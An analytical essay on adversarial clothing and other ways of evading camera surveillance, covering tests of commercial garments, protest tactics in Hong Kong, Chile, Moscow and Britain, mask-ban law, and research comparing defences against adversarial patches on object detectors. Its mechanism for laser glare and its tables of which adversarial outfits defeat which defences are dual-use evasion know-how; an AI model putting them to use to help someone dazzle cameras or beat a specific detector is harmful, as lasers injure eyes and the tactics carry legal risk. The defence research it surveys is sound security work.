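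The repetition makes coincidence unlikely. But it doesn't show whether the pattern or the covering caused the result, since a tablecloth held at the same height would also hide his chest and arms. A shirt held up by hand also hangs flatter than one on a walking person. In Weckert's own video, the software marks every passer-by as a person except the wearer. The detector was therefore working, but the video doesn't show how it would have treated the same man in an ordinary floral shirt.

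Weckert used a generic version of YOLO, says that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and makes no claim about Berlin's system, which outsiders can't test. Some of the publicity claimed more. Ars Electronica, an Austrian organisation for digital art, presented an earlier version in *Digital Camouflage* as a textile that makes its wearer "invisible to AI". Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* opens by claiming that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt. MWN Lifestyle warned that headlines like these overstated what Weckert had demonstrated.

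Berlin's cameras may not use the kind of model that the shirt targets. Software for detecting falls and fights has to estimate a body's pose, and it may do this without first drawing a box around the person.

### One home camera and a pose model

The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* includes a small test of several products on a security camera from Imou, a popular consumer brand in Europe. The reviewer set the camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a person, then walked in front of it, first unprotected and then in each product. All four Yelo Pomelo products and every AntiAI Clothing garment prevented the alert. The review also covered clothes from Cap_able, Oogaly and RiotAssembly but gives no separate results for them.

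The reviewer then tested the garments against a pose model, which marks points on the body, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees, and uses them to estimate how the person is standing or moving. She trained the model with Teachable Machine, a simple web tool from Google, and ran it on a webcam. The garments that had evaded the Imou camera didn't defeat the pose model.

This makes sense if the pose model detects body parts directly, because a shirt leaves the head, hands and legs visible. But many pose systems first run a person detector and then locate joints inside each box it draws, so a pattern that prevents detection could still defeat them. The test changed the camera as well as the software, so some of the difference may come from the webcam's picture or the reviewer's distance from it.

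Reflectacles are glasses designed to interfere with infrared face mapping. Unlike the clothes, they didn't stop the Imou person-detection alert, but they did prevent the reviewer's iPhone from recognising her and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising him. One would expect this, since the glasses cover only part of the face.

The reviewer wasn't selling any of the products, so this is the most independent of the favourable tests, but it is also one of the least detailed. She doesn't say how many walks she did or report one in an ordinary loud shirt. Some home cameras wait a while between alerts, so a second walk soon after the first can fail to trigger one whatever the person is wearing. A repeat of the test would be more reliable with an unprotected walk between every two garments.

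### An orange on the shirt, a face above it

Cap_able, an Italian company that Rachele Didero launched in 2022, knits adversarial patterns into trousers, hoodies and dresses. Its six-person team tests them with YOLO, according to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*. In 2025 the company added a cheaper printed T-shirt, which YOLO classifies as an orange with up to 75% confidence.

That figure is hard to interpret. "Up to" suggests it comes from the best frame, and a detector can draw one box for an orange and another for the wearer. The wearer needs a low score for "person", which the orange figure doesn't include. The label also depends on the model's training, as it did for the teddy-bear patch that Thys and colleagues made. A security camera trained only on people and vehicles can't label anything "orange".

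The Cone article is about fooling facial recognition, but YOLO in its usual form finds objects and doesn't compare faces. In 2023 NtechLab, which makes face recognition software, tested the clothes on software of that kind and announced that it had detected every face in a video Cap_able had provided, as Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports. NtechLab had an obvious interest in this result, but it used the designers' own footage, so it could hardly have picked scenes that made the clothes look bad.

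The two companies' results are compatible, because a jumper can hide a body from YOLO while leaving the face visible. Cone Magazine itself says that cameras can still recognise a wearer when only the face is in the frame. For buyers who want to avoid being identified, NtechLab's test matters much more than the YOLO result.

### Security theatre or visible dissent

On 6 August 2026, the day before the DEF CON launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that he feared such clothing was "mostly security theater", his term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argued that there is no reason to trust the garments without serious testing, and that even a tested one may stop working when the operator updates the software. He didn't want people to rely on them by mistake.

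VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that researchers from Microsoft, Harvard, Swarthmore and Citizen Lab concluded that most published attacks weren't ready for real use. Advocates had approached these researchers about using such techniques where a failure could lead to prison.

Designers usually answer that their clothes make a statement even when they don't work. Bell, who was interviewed in the article that Schneier quotes, agreed that nobody had properly tested the products, but called fashion "a visible sign of resistance" even when the designs don't work perfectly. In Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), Didero calls her clothes objects that "embody an ethical position". She told Cone Magazine that the message remains even when a garment fails to protect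 its wearer. Weckert describes his shirt as a signal that not everyone consents to being read by machines.

This is a fair defence of the clothes as protest, but it doesn't answer Schneier, who was writing about people who buy them for protection. A slogan on an ordinary T-shirt would also signal dissent. The claim that these garments fool cameras sets them apart, and presumably helps to justify charging $77 for Weckert's shirt or $770 for Cap_able's most expensive piece.

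Weckert's position is easier to defend. He wants to show that a piece of fabric can defeat a widely used kind of software, and a demonstration on open-source YOLO is enough for that. Didero imagines people wearing the T-shirt at protests, and she mentions reports that Hungary has used face recognition against people at Budapest Pride. Schneier worries about these wearers, and Cap_able's YOLO tests don't cover the software they would face.

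### Clothes that are easy to search for

A conspicuous garment also makes its wearer easier to find. One of Schneier's readers compared it to wearing full camouflage in a supermarket, where everyone looks for the man in camouflage. Another described young people who move in tight groups, swap clothes and wear near-identical puffer jackets. Looking alike protects them, and an adversarial shirt would make its wearer stand out from the group.

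Software can now do much of the work of reviewing surveillance video. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes a demonstration in which an executive of the company Vintra searched a month of video from about ten fixed cameras and some body cameras at a transit centre in San Jose, California. If such a tool accepts descriptions of clothing, a dense, brightly coloured geometric pattern would be among the easiest things to search for.

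How much this matters depends on how the tool works. If it indexes only people whom a detector has found, a pattern that defeats the detector also keeps its wearer out of the index. But no shirt has worked in every frame, and each frame where it fails adds an entry with an unmistakable description. The camera also still records the wearer, so an officer who knows roughly when and where to look can find them in the footage by eye.

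The noRecognition clothes may make their wearers especially easy to identify because Swearingen generates each pattern for a single person. Once someone has connected a pattern to its owner, it works much like a number plate. A wrapped car, such as Swearingen's old Yaris, has the same problem because few others look like it. Flock's system can follow cars without reading their plates, as Schneier noted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026).

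### How much a few successes can prove

If a designer walks past a camera once in a new shirt and the camera misses them, that result rules out only success rates below 5% for the shirt. A shirt with a lower rate would produce a miss less than 5% of the time, and statisticians commonly treat results that rare as unlikely to be luck. The table shows how the limit rises with more walks, if the walks are independent and the camera misses the wearer every time.

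| Walks, all successful | 1 | 3 | 10 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible success rate | 5% | 37% | 74% | 90% |

Even these limits hold only if the designer reports every walk. Someone who tries ten shirts once each, when each works 20% of the time, has an 89% chance of at least one success. Selective reporting doesn't require dishonesty, because people naturally film what works and go back to the computer when it doesn't. Outsiders can't always check the results. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera operators can't train on them, but this also prevents independent testers from trying them.

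For anyone who needs to stay hidden, a garment's failures are more informative than its successes. One clear recognition shows that the garment can't guarantee protection under those conditions, while one miss shows very little about how well it works. A designer who wanted to convince Schneier could fix the camera and the number of walks in advance, include a plain garment and a random print for comparison, let someone else run the test, and publish every result.

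## What protesters have done: face coverings, lasers and umbrellas

Far more people have covered their faces at protests than have worn an adversarial shirt. Protesters have mostly used things that block or dazzle a camera regardless of its software. Evidence on these tactics comes from journalists, courts and arrest figures. It includes no comparison groups, and police forces seldom disclose how they identified the people they arrested.

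### Black clothes and umbrellas in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong protests began in June 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and grew into a wider movement against the government. In *Kwok Wing Hang and Others v Chief Executive in Council* (2020), the city's Court of Final Appeal described groups of protesters who dressed in black, with few distinguishing features, and covered their faces with gas masks, balaclavas, goggles, sunglasses or surgical masks.

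The matching clothes also helped conceal protesters, because a masked person in black is hard to pick out of a crowd in black. Many of the coverings, such as gas masks and goggles, were for protection from tear gas rather than for hiding from cameras. Police used tear gas 5,501 times between 9 June and 4 October.

A 22-year-old volunteer first aider told CNN that she hid her face because she feared the police might blame her for a crime she hadn't committed, or identify her online later. Protesters used umbrellas to block security cameras and ward off tear gas. They also bought new SIM cards, used code names, and travelled on single-journey tickets instead of travel cards registered in their names. An umbrella blocks a camera's view from only one side, whatever software the operator runs, and it doesn't prevent tracking through a phone or travel card.

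It isn't clear how much the police used face recognition against protesters. Fortune (2019) reported that the police refused requests for information about their use of it, which made protesters more suspicious. After a night of protest, cameras in underground stations were often smashed, covered in paint or hanging from their wires. In at least one case, the police tried to use a protester's face to unlock his phone. Mozur (2019) described officers who grabbed Colin Cheung by the jaw and held his head in front of his iPhone. They failed because he had disabled face login as they seized him.

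### The smart lampposts

In late August 2019, Hong Kong protesters tore up about 20 "smart" lampposts, which carried cameras and Bluetooth detectors, according to The Standard's *Panel proposes smart lampposts stripped of cams Bluetooth*. The city had initially installed 50. On 24 August, the Hong Kong Government (2019) said the lampposts collected data on traffic and air quality and had no face recognition. In an interview with CNN (2019), the activist Joshua Wong asked whether the government could guarantee that it would never add face recognition.

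If the government's statement was accurate, the protesters were wrong about what the lampposts could do that summer. Wong's question was still a good one, because an operator can connect an existing camera to new software. A technical panel recommended replacing the lampposts' cameras and Bluetooth detectors to ease privacy concerns, but the Hong Kong Police Force now lists smart lampposts among the places it mounts its own cameras. At the end of 2025 the city had about 11,000 surveillance cameras, of which the police had installed 5,000, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026).

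Of these tactics, only breaking a camera has a lasting effect on the equipment. It is also a crime, and it doesn't affect other cameras nearby or footage already stored elsewhere.

### How a bright beam affects a camera

BuzzFeed News' *Facial Recognition And Undercover Cops* describes green and blue laser beams lighting up the streets on nights when protesters faced the police, who responded with bright white lights. A viral tweet said the protesters were using lasers to avoid face recognition cameras. The Independent's *Hong Kong protesters use lasers to avoid facial recognition cameras* repeated the claim and credited a video by the freelance journalist Alessandra Bocchi with revealing the tactic. Such a video can show where people pointed their lasers, but checking whether the lasers worked would require footage from the cameras they were aimed at.

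The principle is sound, though. Each pixel in a camera's sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it during an exposure. Once a pixel is full, it reads as pure white however much more light arrives. In some sensors the surplus charge spills into neighbouring pixels, and reflections inside the lens spread the glare further across the picture.

Suppose a camera pixel can hold at most 10,000 units of charge. In normal light, a pixel showing skin collects 4,000 units and one showing an eyebrow collects 2,000. If glare adds 7,000 to both, the skin pixel stops at 10,000 and the eyebrow pixel reaches 9,000, which halves the difference between them. If glare adds 9,000, both stop at 10,000 and the eyebrow can't be distinguished from the skin. The camera may also shorten its exposure automatically in response, which darkens the rest of the scene.

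A laser's effect on a camera usually ends when the beam is removed, because the sensor clears its pixels before each new exposure. The picture may take slightly longer to recover if the automatic exposure has to readjust. A powerful enough laser can permanently damage pixels, but the damage is often limited to spots or lines, which may leave the rest of the picture usable.

A laser's effect doesn't depend on the recognition model, because every model receives the same white patch where the camera's pixels are saturated. It therefore avoids the transfer problem of computed patterns, which may not work on models other than those they were designed against. But a laser affects only the camera it hits, and only while someone keeps it on the lens, so other cameras keep recording and software can still use the frames from before and after. A visible beam also shows where the person holding the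 laser is.

### A drone in Santiago

Protesters in Chile used lasers against police and aircraft in the same year. On 12 November 2019, dozens of beams converged on a police drone over Santiago, and the drone veered out of control and fell, according to Stubley (2019), in *Protesters use lasers to tackle heavily armed police and bring down drone*. The War Zone attributed the fall to light hitting the drone's optics from many angles, which is plausible because many drones use cameras to hold their position. But the video doesn't rule out that the operator lost the picture and tried to land. The incident doesn't show whether lasers interfere with facial recognition.

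The beams are dangerous to people. The eye's lens focuses a laser onto a tiny spot on the retina, where a strong beam can do permanent damage before a person can blink. Anyone near the target is at risk, including other protesters and journalists. Light that hits a cockpit can spread across the windscreen and dazzle the pilot. Three days before the drone fell, Chilean police warned about lasers aimed at their helicopter pilots. An expert interviewed in Nextgov's *How Chilean Protesters Took Down a Drone With Standard Laser Pointers* said that lasers of this type are more hazardous to humans than to drones.

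Carrying a laser could also lead to arrest. Hong Kong police arrested a student with ten laser pointers on suspicion of possessing offensive weapons. They later released him, but the arrest angered protesters, and a crowd shone lasers at the city's Space Museum to mock the idea that the pointers were weapons. Hong Kong Watch's *Timeline of arrests, prosecutions and sentencing 2020* (2020) records an 11-month sentence for a lifeguard who had a laser pointer, three cutters and a spiked ring for magic shows. By the end of July 2020, prosecutors had charged 316 people with possessing offensive weapons of all kinds, according to The Standard's *More than 660 prosecuted for riots*.

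### A cardboard figure in the Moscow underground

The clearest case of face recognition used against a protester comes from Moscow. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), more than 3,000 of the city's cameras had live face recognition by September 2017, and the authorities extended it to the underground in spring 2018. In August 2019 Glukhin travelled on the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. The court records that he was later convicted of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

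The investigation began when police found photographs and a video of the demonstration on a public Telegram channel during routine internet monitoring. According to Glukhin, as reported in a summary of the judgment, they identified him by running face recognition on screenshots, collected recordings from the underground stations he had passed through, and used live face recognition several days later to find and arrest him.

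On this account, Glukhin would have had to hide from the station's cameras during the demonstration, keep his face out of every photograph that other people took, and avoid the cameras on ordinary journeys for days afterwards. A disguise worn only during the demonstration would not have been enough.

The court ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that using face recognition on peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect, and that live face recognition needed especially strong safeguards. Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the court did not rule out police use altogether.

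### Hong Kong's mask ban

On 5 October 2019, Hong Kong banned face coverings at public gatherings, including lawful and peaceful ones, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. The Hong Kong Government's *Prohibition on Face Covering Regulation* (2019) defined a facial covering as any article that covers all or part of a face, "including paint", so computed face paint like the kind Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested would have counted.

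The government said it introduced the ban because masks made people bolder and obstructed the police. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), its lawyer argued that people behind masks think they needn't obey the law "or even morals". Evidence before the courts described masked people who joined peaceful crowds and then started violence. Of 103 gatherings that the police had allowed between June and early October, 28 ended in violence. The other 75 didn't, which also supports the ban's opponents, because the ban applied to gatherings like those too.

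In November 2019 the lower court struck down almost the whole regulation. It accepted the aims but found the ban much too broad, which could criminalise wearing a surgical mask at a lawful march. *Hong Kong's Anti-mask Law* (Yam, 2019) reports that the judges also noted that protests had escalated since the ban, and suggested that the government had failed to prove it effective.

The appeal courts reversed most of this ruling. In April 2020 the Court of Appeal restored the ban for unauthorised assemblies, but not for lawful meetings and marches. In December 2020 the Court of Final Appeal restored it for those as well. According to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Summary of Judgment* (2020), the main reasons were that the ban had to be preventive because a peaceful gathering could turn violent quickly, and that the loss of rights was relatively minor because people could still demonstrate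 without a mask. A police power to order anyone in a public place to uncover their face remained void because the government had not appealed that point.

The highest court treated the link between a mask ban and better policing as largely a matter of "logic and common sense". That was enough to settle the legal question, but neither side seems to have measured how often masks prevented the police from identifying someone.

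### Mask-free zones in Britain

England and Wales adopted a narrower offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an inspector can designate an area if police reasonably believe that a protest there is likely to involve crime, or already has, and that the designation would help to prevent or control it. Anyone in the area who wears or uses an item that conceals their identity risks a month in prison and a £1,000 fine, with exemptions for health, religion and work. The factsheet gives a maximum of 48 hours for a designation, while *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the civil liberties organisation Liberty, gives 24, which may be the limit before any extension.

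Police could already order people in a designated area to remove their masks. The government argues that protesters would obey, then put them back on elsewhere, and that some use masks to avoid conviction for crimes. Its factsheet gives no estimate of how many offenders have avoided conviction this way.

Liberty replies that people have good reasons to cover their faces. Some want to avoid police surveillance or fear that strangers will publish their personal details online, some are vulnerable to infection, and some wear a keffiyeh as a political statement. Liberty also points out that the exemptions are a defence, so the police can still arrest a woman in a niqab or a man in a medical mask, who would have to explain later. The threat of arrest may matter more to someone deciding whether to attend a protest than the chance of winning in court.

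Police forces soon began to use the law. Kent Police (2026) announced a ban in Dover for a weekend in July. In August, Avon and Somerset Police (2026) said that officers would first give people a chance to uncover their faces or leave. The force arrested three men for concealing their identity at a march and counter-protest in Bristol that drew about 450 people. London police authorised officers to have face coverings removed at events on 25 October.

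The law works poorly against protests the police don't expect, because they have to designate the area first. In September about 150 people, many of them masked, arrived at the Port of Dover without notice and disrupted traffic for hours. The UK Government reported no arrests. A senior Kent officer said that wearing a face covering "is not, in itself, sufficient" for an offence, according to Sky News' *Officers injured and vehicles damaged during anti-migrant protest in Portsmouth* (2026). By the following weekend the police had time to prepare and banned masks at a planned rally and counter-protest in southern England, as AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* reported.

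### Cameras on the way to the march

London police first used live face recognition in a protest operation on 16 May 2026, according to Statewatch (2026). They placed cameras at Euston and King's Cross stations, where many people going to a far-right rally were likely to arrive, so anyone who came that way and put on a mask only when the march began would already have passed the cameras. Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) reports that one early arrest was of a man wanted over an incident in Birmingham two days before.

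Police can also use face recognition on handheld devices. In November 2026, 100 London officers were trying them out, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology. An officer could use such a device on a crowd in a mask-free zone, where covering the face is a crime. So besides helping officers recognise people by eye, a mask ban takes away the covering that works against the widest range of software.

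Mask laws and police use of face recognition vary by country. During Hong Kong's 2019 debate, Legislative Council members cited mask laws in Canada, France, Sweden, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Germany and Austria. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and some date from campaigns against the Ku Klux Klan. Nassau County, next to New York City, banned masks in 2024, with exemptions for health and religion. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters in October 2026, according to a report linked in Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

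### Did the tactics make people harder to identify?

The best evidence that face coverings hindered the police comes from the Hong Kong case over the mask ban. The Court of Final Appeal accepted that concealment had hampered investigations, and the ban's opponents didn't challenge the evidence for this. But the government, which was defending the ban, supplied that evidence, and the court's account of it includes no count of unsolved cases.

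The same judgment makes it possible to compare arrests before and after the ban:

| Period in 2019 | Days | Arrests | Arrests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 4 October | 118 | 2,137 | 18 |
| 5 October to 14 November | 41 | 2,184 | 53 |

The daily arrest rate almost tripled. Part of the increase came from the ban itself, as police had arrested 632 people for breaking it by mid-November, according to South China Morning Post's *Anti-mask law to quell Hong Kong protests ruled unconstitutional by High Court*. Even without those arrests, the rate would have been 38 a day, about twice the earlier rate. Violence also worsened over the same weeks, which would have led to more arrests even without a ban. The figures do show that a mask offers little protection against an officer close enough to grab its wearer.

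Many of the arrests in summer 2019 took place at the end of street clashes, as BuzzFeed News reported, when police didn't need to know anyone's name. Other arrests, such as that of a Telegram group's administrator, clearly didn't depend on recognizing a face in a crowd. Privacy International's *Facial recognition increases risk for Hong Kong street protesters* argues that face recognition added the risk of arrest long afterwards, even for people who had escaped in a large crowd. This was a real possibility, but nobody has published a figure for how often it happened.

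Hong Kong police made 10,242 arrests connected with the protests over 20 months and charged 2,521 people, according to Ng in *Hong Kong protests*. About three quarters of the arrests had not led to a charge by then. Masks may have weakened the evidence in some of these cases, but police also arrest people they never had much evidence against. The totals don't show how many people police caught on the spot and how many they traced through each of the other methods, such as phones, informants, social media or cameras.

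Police can't always identify people from photographs, even where they have face recognition. After the London protests of 16 May, the Metropolitan Police published pictures of 14 people they still wanted to identify. The pictures may have been poor, the people may not have been in the police database, or their faces may have been partly covered. To measure the effect of masks, researchers would need to compare the shares of masked and unmasked people filmed committing offences whom police eventually identified.

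Computed patterns don't appear in any of these accounts. No well-documented protest has involved large numbers of people wearing them, so it is unknown how well they work in crowds. Protesters had cheaper options that didn't depend on guessing which software the police used.

The patterns might have one legal advantage. The British offence covers items that conceal the wearer's identity, and an officer might struggle to argue that a shirt does so while their face is visible.

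## Experiments with defences against adversarial patterns

A computed pattern depends on the model behind the camera, so the operator can respond by changing the model or adding to it. Researchers have tried four main defences: covering the pattern before the detector processes the picture, limiting the abnormal signals the pattern causes inside the network, training the network on pictures that include attacks, and masking the picture in ways that come with a mathematical guarantee.

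A defence that stops existing patterns may still fail against new ones. The harder test is an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker knows about the defence and computes the pattern against the defended system.

### Finding the pattern and covering it

Some defences look for regions that are busier than their surroundings, because computed patterns are usually busier than the clothes and walls around them. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) tones down the regions where neighbouring pixels differ most. Jedi slides a small window across the picture, measures how unpredictable the pixels inside it are, and paints over the most unpredictable regions. Other defences use a second network trained to recognise patches. Segment and Complete (SAC) marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, completes the patch's shape and removes it from the picture, while NAPGuard draws a box around the patch.

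*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. With no defence, the patches cut the detectors' average precision for people to 31%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76%. NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet let the fewest attacks succeed, so a defence doesn't need to outline a patch exactly to stop an attack.

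PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, so a camera recording ten frames a second would produce 300 more while PAD processed the first. PAD also did worse on photographs of printed patches than on edited images, because it tended to mistake people for patches. If a defence covers the person along with the pattern, the detector can't find them.

Most of these methods reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured an average precision on the INRIA photographs of 96.2% for an undefended detector, 96.2% with SAC, 95.9% with LGS and 92.3% with Jedi.

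Defences that learn from examples depend heavily on the patches they were trained on. Against one older "invisibility cloak" pattern, average precision with SAC was only 4%. It rose to 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which didn't include that pattern either. But AD-YOLO, which teaches the detector itself to recognise patches, improved only from 18% to 22% on the same pattern.

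An attacker can get past LGS by making the pattern smoother. Jedi is harder to evade this way, because making a pattern more predictable also makes it less effective. PAD resisted adaptive attacks best, but partly because it contains a large, complex model that makes the attacker's gradients hard to compute. Its protection is therefore weaker than this result suggests, since an attacker might find another way to search for a pattern.

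### Clipping abnormal signals

A patch often produces unusually large values inside a convolutional network, which can obscure the signals from the rest of the person. Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) caps these values. It hardly slows the detector, since it only adds a simple operation to the network's existing calculations. In tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points in simulated scenes but did not lower it on the INRIA photographs.

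Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found that FNC's protection depends on the size of the patch. At the usual size, a patch cut the undefended detector's average precision to 37%, while FNC kept it at 53% or more, even under an adaptive attack. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and high, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one under the adaptive attack.

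People don't carry boards that big, but a shirt and trousers cover even more of the body, so the researchers tested clothes next.

### Nine defences and one outfit

Zhang and colleagues fitted nine defences to the same base detector, Faster R-CNN. Five cover or suppress suspicious regions: LGS, Jedi, SAC, NAPGuard and IDBD, which combines the ideas behind LGS and Jedi. FNC and APE limit abnormal signals, and UDF surrounds every picture with a computed border meant to counteract patches. The ninth is an adversarially trained version of the detector.

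They computed four patterns: one against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained version, one against the version with FNC, and one against all three together. They had each pattern printed and sewn into a shirt and trousers. The last three patterns are adaptive attacks, at least on the versions used to compute them.

Two people between 178 and 188 centimetres tall turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. A frame counted as a successful attack if the detector drew no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 that overlapped the wearer by more than 0.5. The table shows the attack success rates.

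| Version of the detector | Clothes for undefended | Clothes for adversarially trained | Clothes for FNC | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.5% | 76.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 13.3% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
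| APE | 92.2% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 96.1% |

The clothes made for the undefended detector fooled it in 96.1% of frames, but fooled the adversarially trained version in only 5.5%. That version was trained on pictures covered in faint noise, not on these clothes. So an operator can sometimes defeat a pattern already in circulation by retraining the model, without having a copy of the pattern.

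The protection didn't last when attackers computed clothes on the retrained model itself, which these clothes fooled in 76.6% of frames. The outfit computed on all three versions fooled the retrained model in 64.8% of frames and every other defended version more often.

Seven of the nine defences played no part in the design of that outfit, but all seven are additions to the same trained detector. If an addition fails to remove the pattern, the pattern reaches the network it was computed to fool. The study therefore doesn't show that the pattern would transfer to a different detector, such as a YOLO model, with or without a defence.

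SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same rates as the undefended detector in all four columns. They probably never flagged the clothes, since both were trained to find patches rather than whole outfits.

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/128, so the results probably come from 128 frames per outfit, and 5.5% would be seven frames. Frames from a slow turn resemble each other, and there were only two wearers. These limitations can't explain a difference as large as 96.1% against 5.5%, but they could change the order of defences that are a few points apart.

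The defences generally did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern faced the camera. Viewed from the front, the outfit for all three versions succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Averaged over all angles, its success rate fell with distance against most defences but stayed above 20% at every distance tested. The rate didn't fall against the adversarially trained version, probably because that version is worse at detecting small figures.

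Simulations of the same clothes gave similar results, with some exceptions. Here the table shows average precision in detecting people, so a low figure means the attack succeeded.

| Version of the detector | Random pattern | Clothes for undefended | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 94% | 63% | 11% |
| FNC | 89% | 8% | 4% |
| LGS | 89% | 1% | 1% |
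| IDBD | 88% | 2% | 1% |
| SAC | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| APE | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| UDF | 73% | 2% | 2% |
| Jedi | 89% | 5% | 17% |
| NAPGuard | 87% | 0% | 1% |

The random pattern barely affected the undefended detector, but with SAC, average precision was only 48%. SAC may have misclassified the loud clothing as a patch and removed much of the person with it. Jedi was the best defence against the outfit for all three versions in simulation but only the fifth best on camera, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unrealistic rendering. When they repeated the simulation with another detector, FCOS, and clothes made to attack it, none of the nine defended versions scored above 7%.

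### Training on attacked images

Li, Zhu and colleagues developed PBCAT, a form of adversarial training designed to protect detectors against adversarial patches and clothes. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The program divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes would affect the detector most. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture to prepare the model for patterns that cover more than a small area. Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing.

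The researchers then computed new attacks on each defended model. In simulation, the repeating texture of 2022 and the camouflage of 2023 cut the undefended detector's average precision to less than 1%. None of ten defences without adversarial training kept it above 6%. An earlier form of adversarial training kept it at 30.5% against the texture and 39.6% against the camouflage, and PBCAT kept it at 60.2% and 56.4%.

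PBCAT lowered average precision on the INRIA photographs from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the earlier method. Once trained, the model runs as fast as before, which matters to an operator with many cameras. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) likewise notes that finding and removing patches in shops takes time and can limit how many frames the system processes, while robust training adds no delay.

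Patterns made for the undefended detector mostly failed against the PBCAT version. One patch cut the undefended detector's score to 31.7%, while the PBCAT version scored 90.9%. A more natural-looking patch cut the undefended detector's score to 54.4%, while the PBCAT version scored 86.3%.

Zhang's group did not include PBCAT among the nine defences it tested, and 60% may be too optimistic against a determined attacker. Both studies tested the earlier adversarially trained model, which scored 30 to 40% against the texture and the camouflage but only 6% against the clothes that Zhang and colleagues computed for it. The pattern on those clothes didn't have to repeat or look like camouflage, so the program could adjust every pixel freely. A pattern computed for PBCAT in the same way would probably lower PBCAT's score too.

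The results also varied by detector. A transformer-based model trained with PBCAT kept only 17% against the repeating texture, and FCOS kept 26% against the camouflage. The researchers didn't test YOLO, the family most often used in this literature, because PBCAT needs a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO. They also ran a Faster R-CNN model on four videos of people in adversarial clothes. It detected the wearers in most frames, but they don't report the rates.

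The operator of a face recognition system can weaken some attacks just by changing the face detector, but attackers can adapt. When Croft and colleagues computed their digital attacks for several face detectors and resizing methods, the attacks transferred up to 27% better.

### Guarantees for small patches

All the defences described so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified defences come with a proof that, for some pictures, no patch of any design up to a stated size can change the result.

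*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence against adversarial patches for image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. The method runs the classifier repeatedly, each time with a mask over a different part of the picture, using enough positions that at least one must hide any patch of the stated size. If every run gives the same label, the method accepts it.

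If the labels differ, the method tests each minority label by adding a second mask to the image that produced it, again in every position. If the first mask hid the patch, the second should not change the label, so the method accepts the minority label. If the patch was still visible, some position of the second mask will hide it and probably change the label, so the method rejects that label. If it rejects every minority label, it uses the majority one.

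On ImageNet, with 1,000 possible labels, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly. For 62.1% of pictures, it guaranteed the right label against any square patch covering 2% of the picture. It has to run the classifier many times for each picture.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to detectors. The program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it covers one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse, which makes 120 runs. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it. If the detector finds the person on that side, the patch can't prevent that detection. The program then merges duplicate boxes while preserving this guarantee.

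ObjectSeeker lost only about one percentage point of average precision on ordinary pictures. Against a patch covering 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee detection of 58.9% of objects when the patch was far from the object, but only 18.0% when it could lie on the object, as clothing does. The guaranteed box only has to overlap some part of the object. These figures are for one detector and a collection with 20 kinds of object.

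A patch covering 1% of a full high-definition frame is larger than a person 200 pixels tall and 70 wide, who fills only 0.7% of it. If the pattern covers a full outfit, almost any line that avoids it leaves only the head or feet on the side without the pattern, and the detector would have to recognise a person from those.

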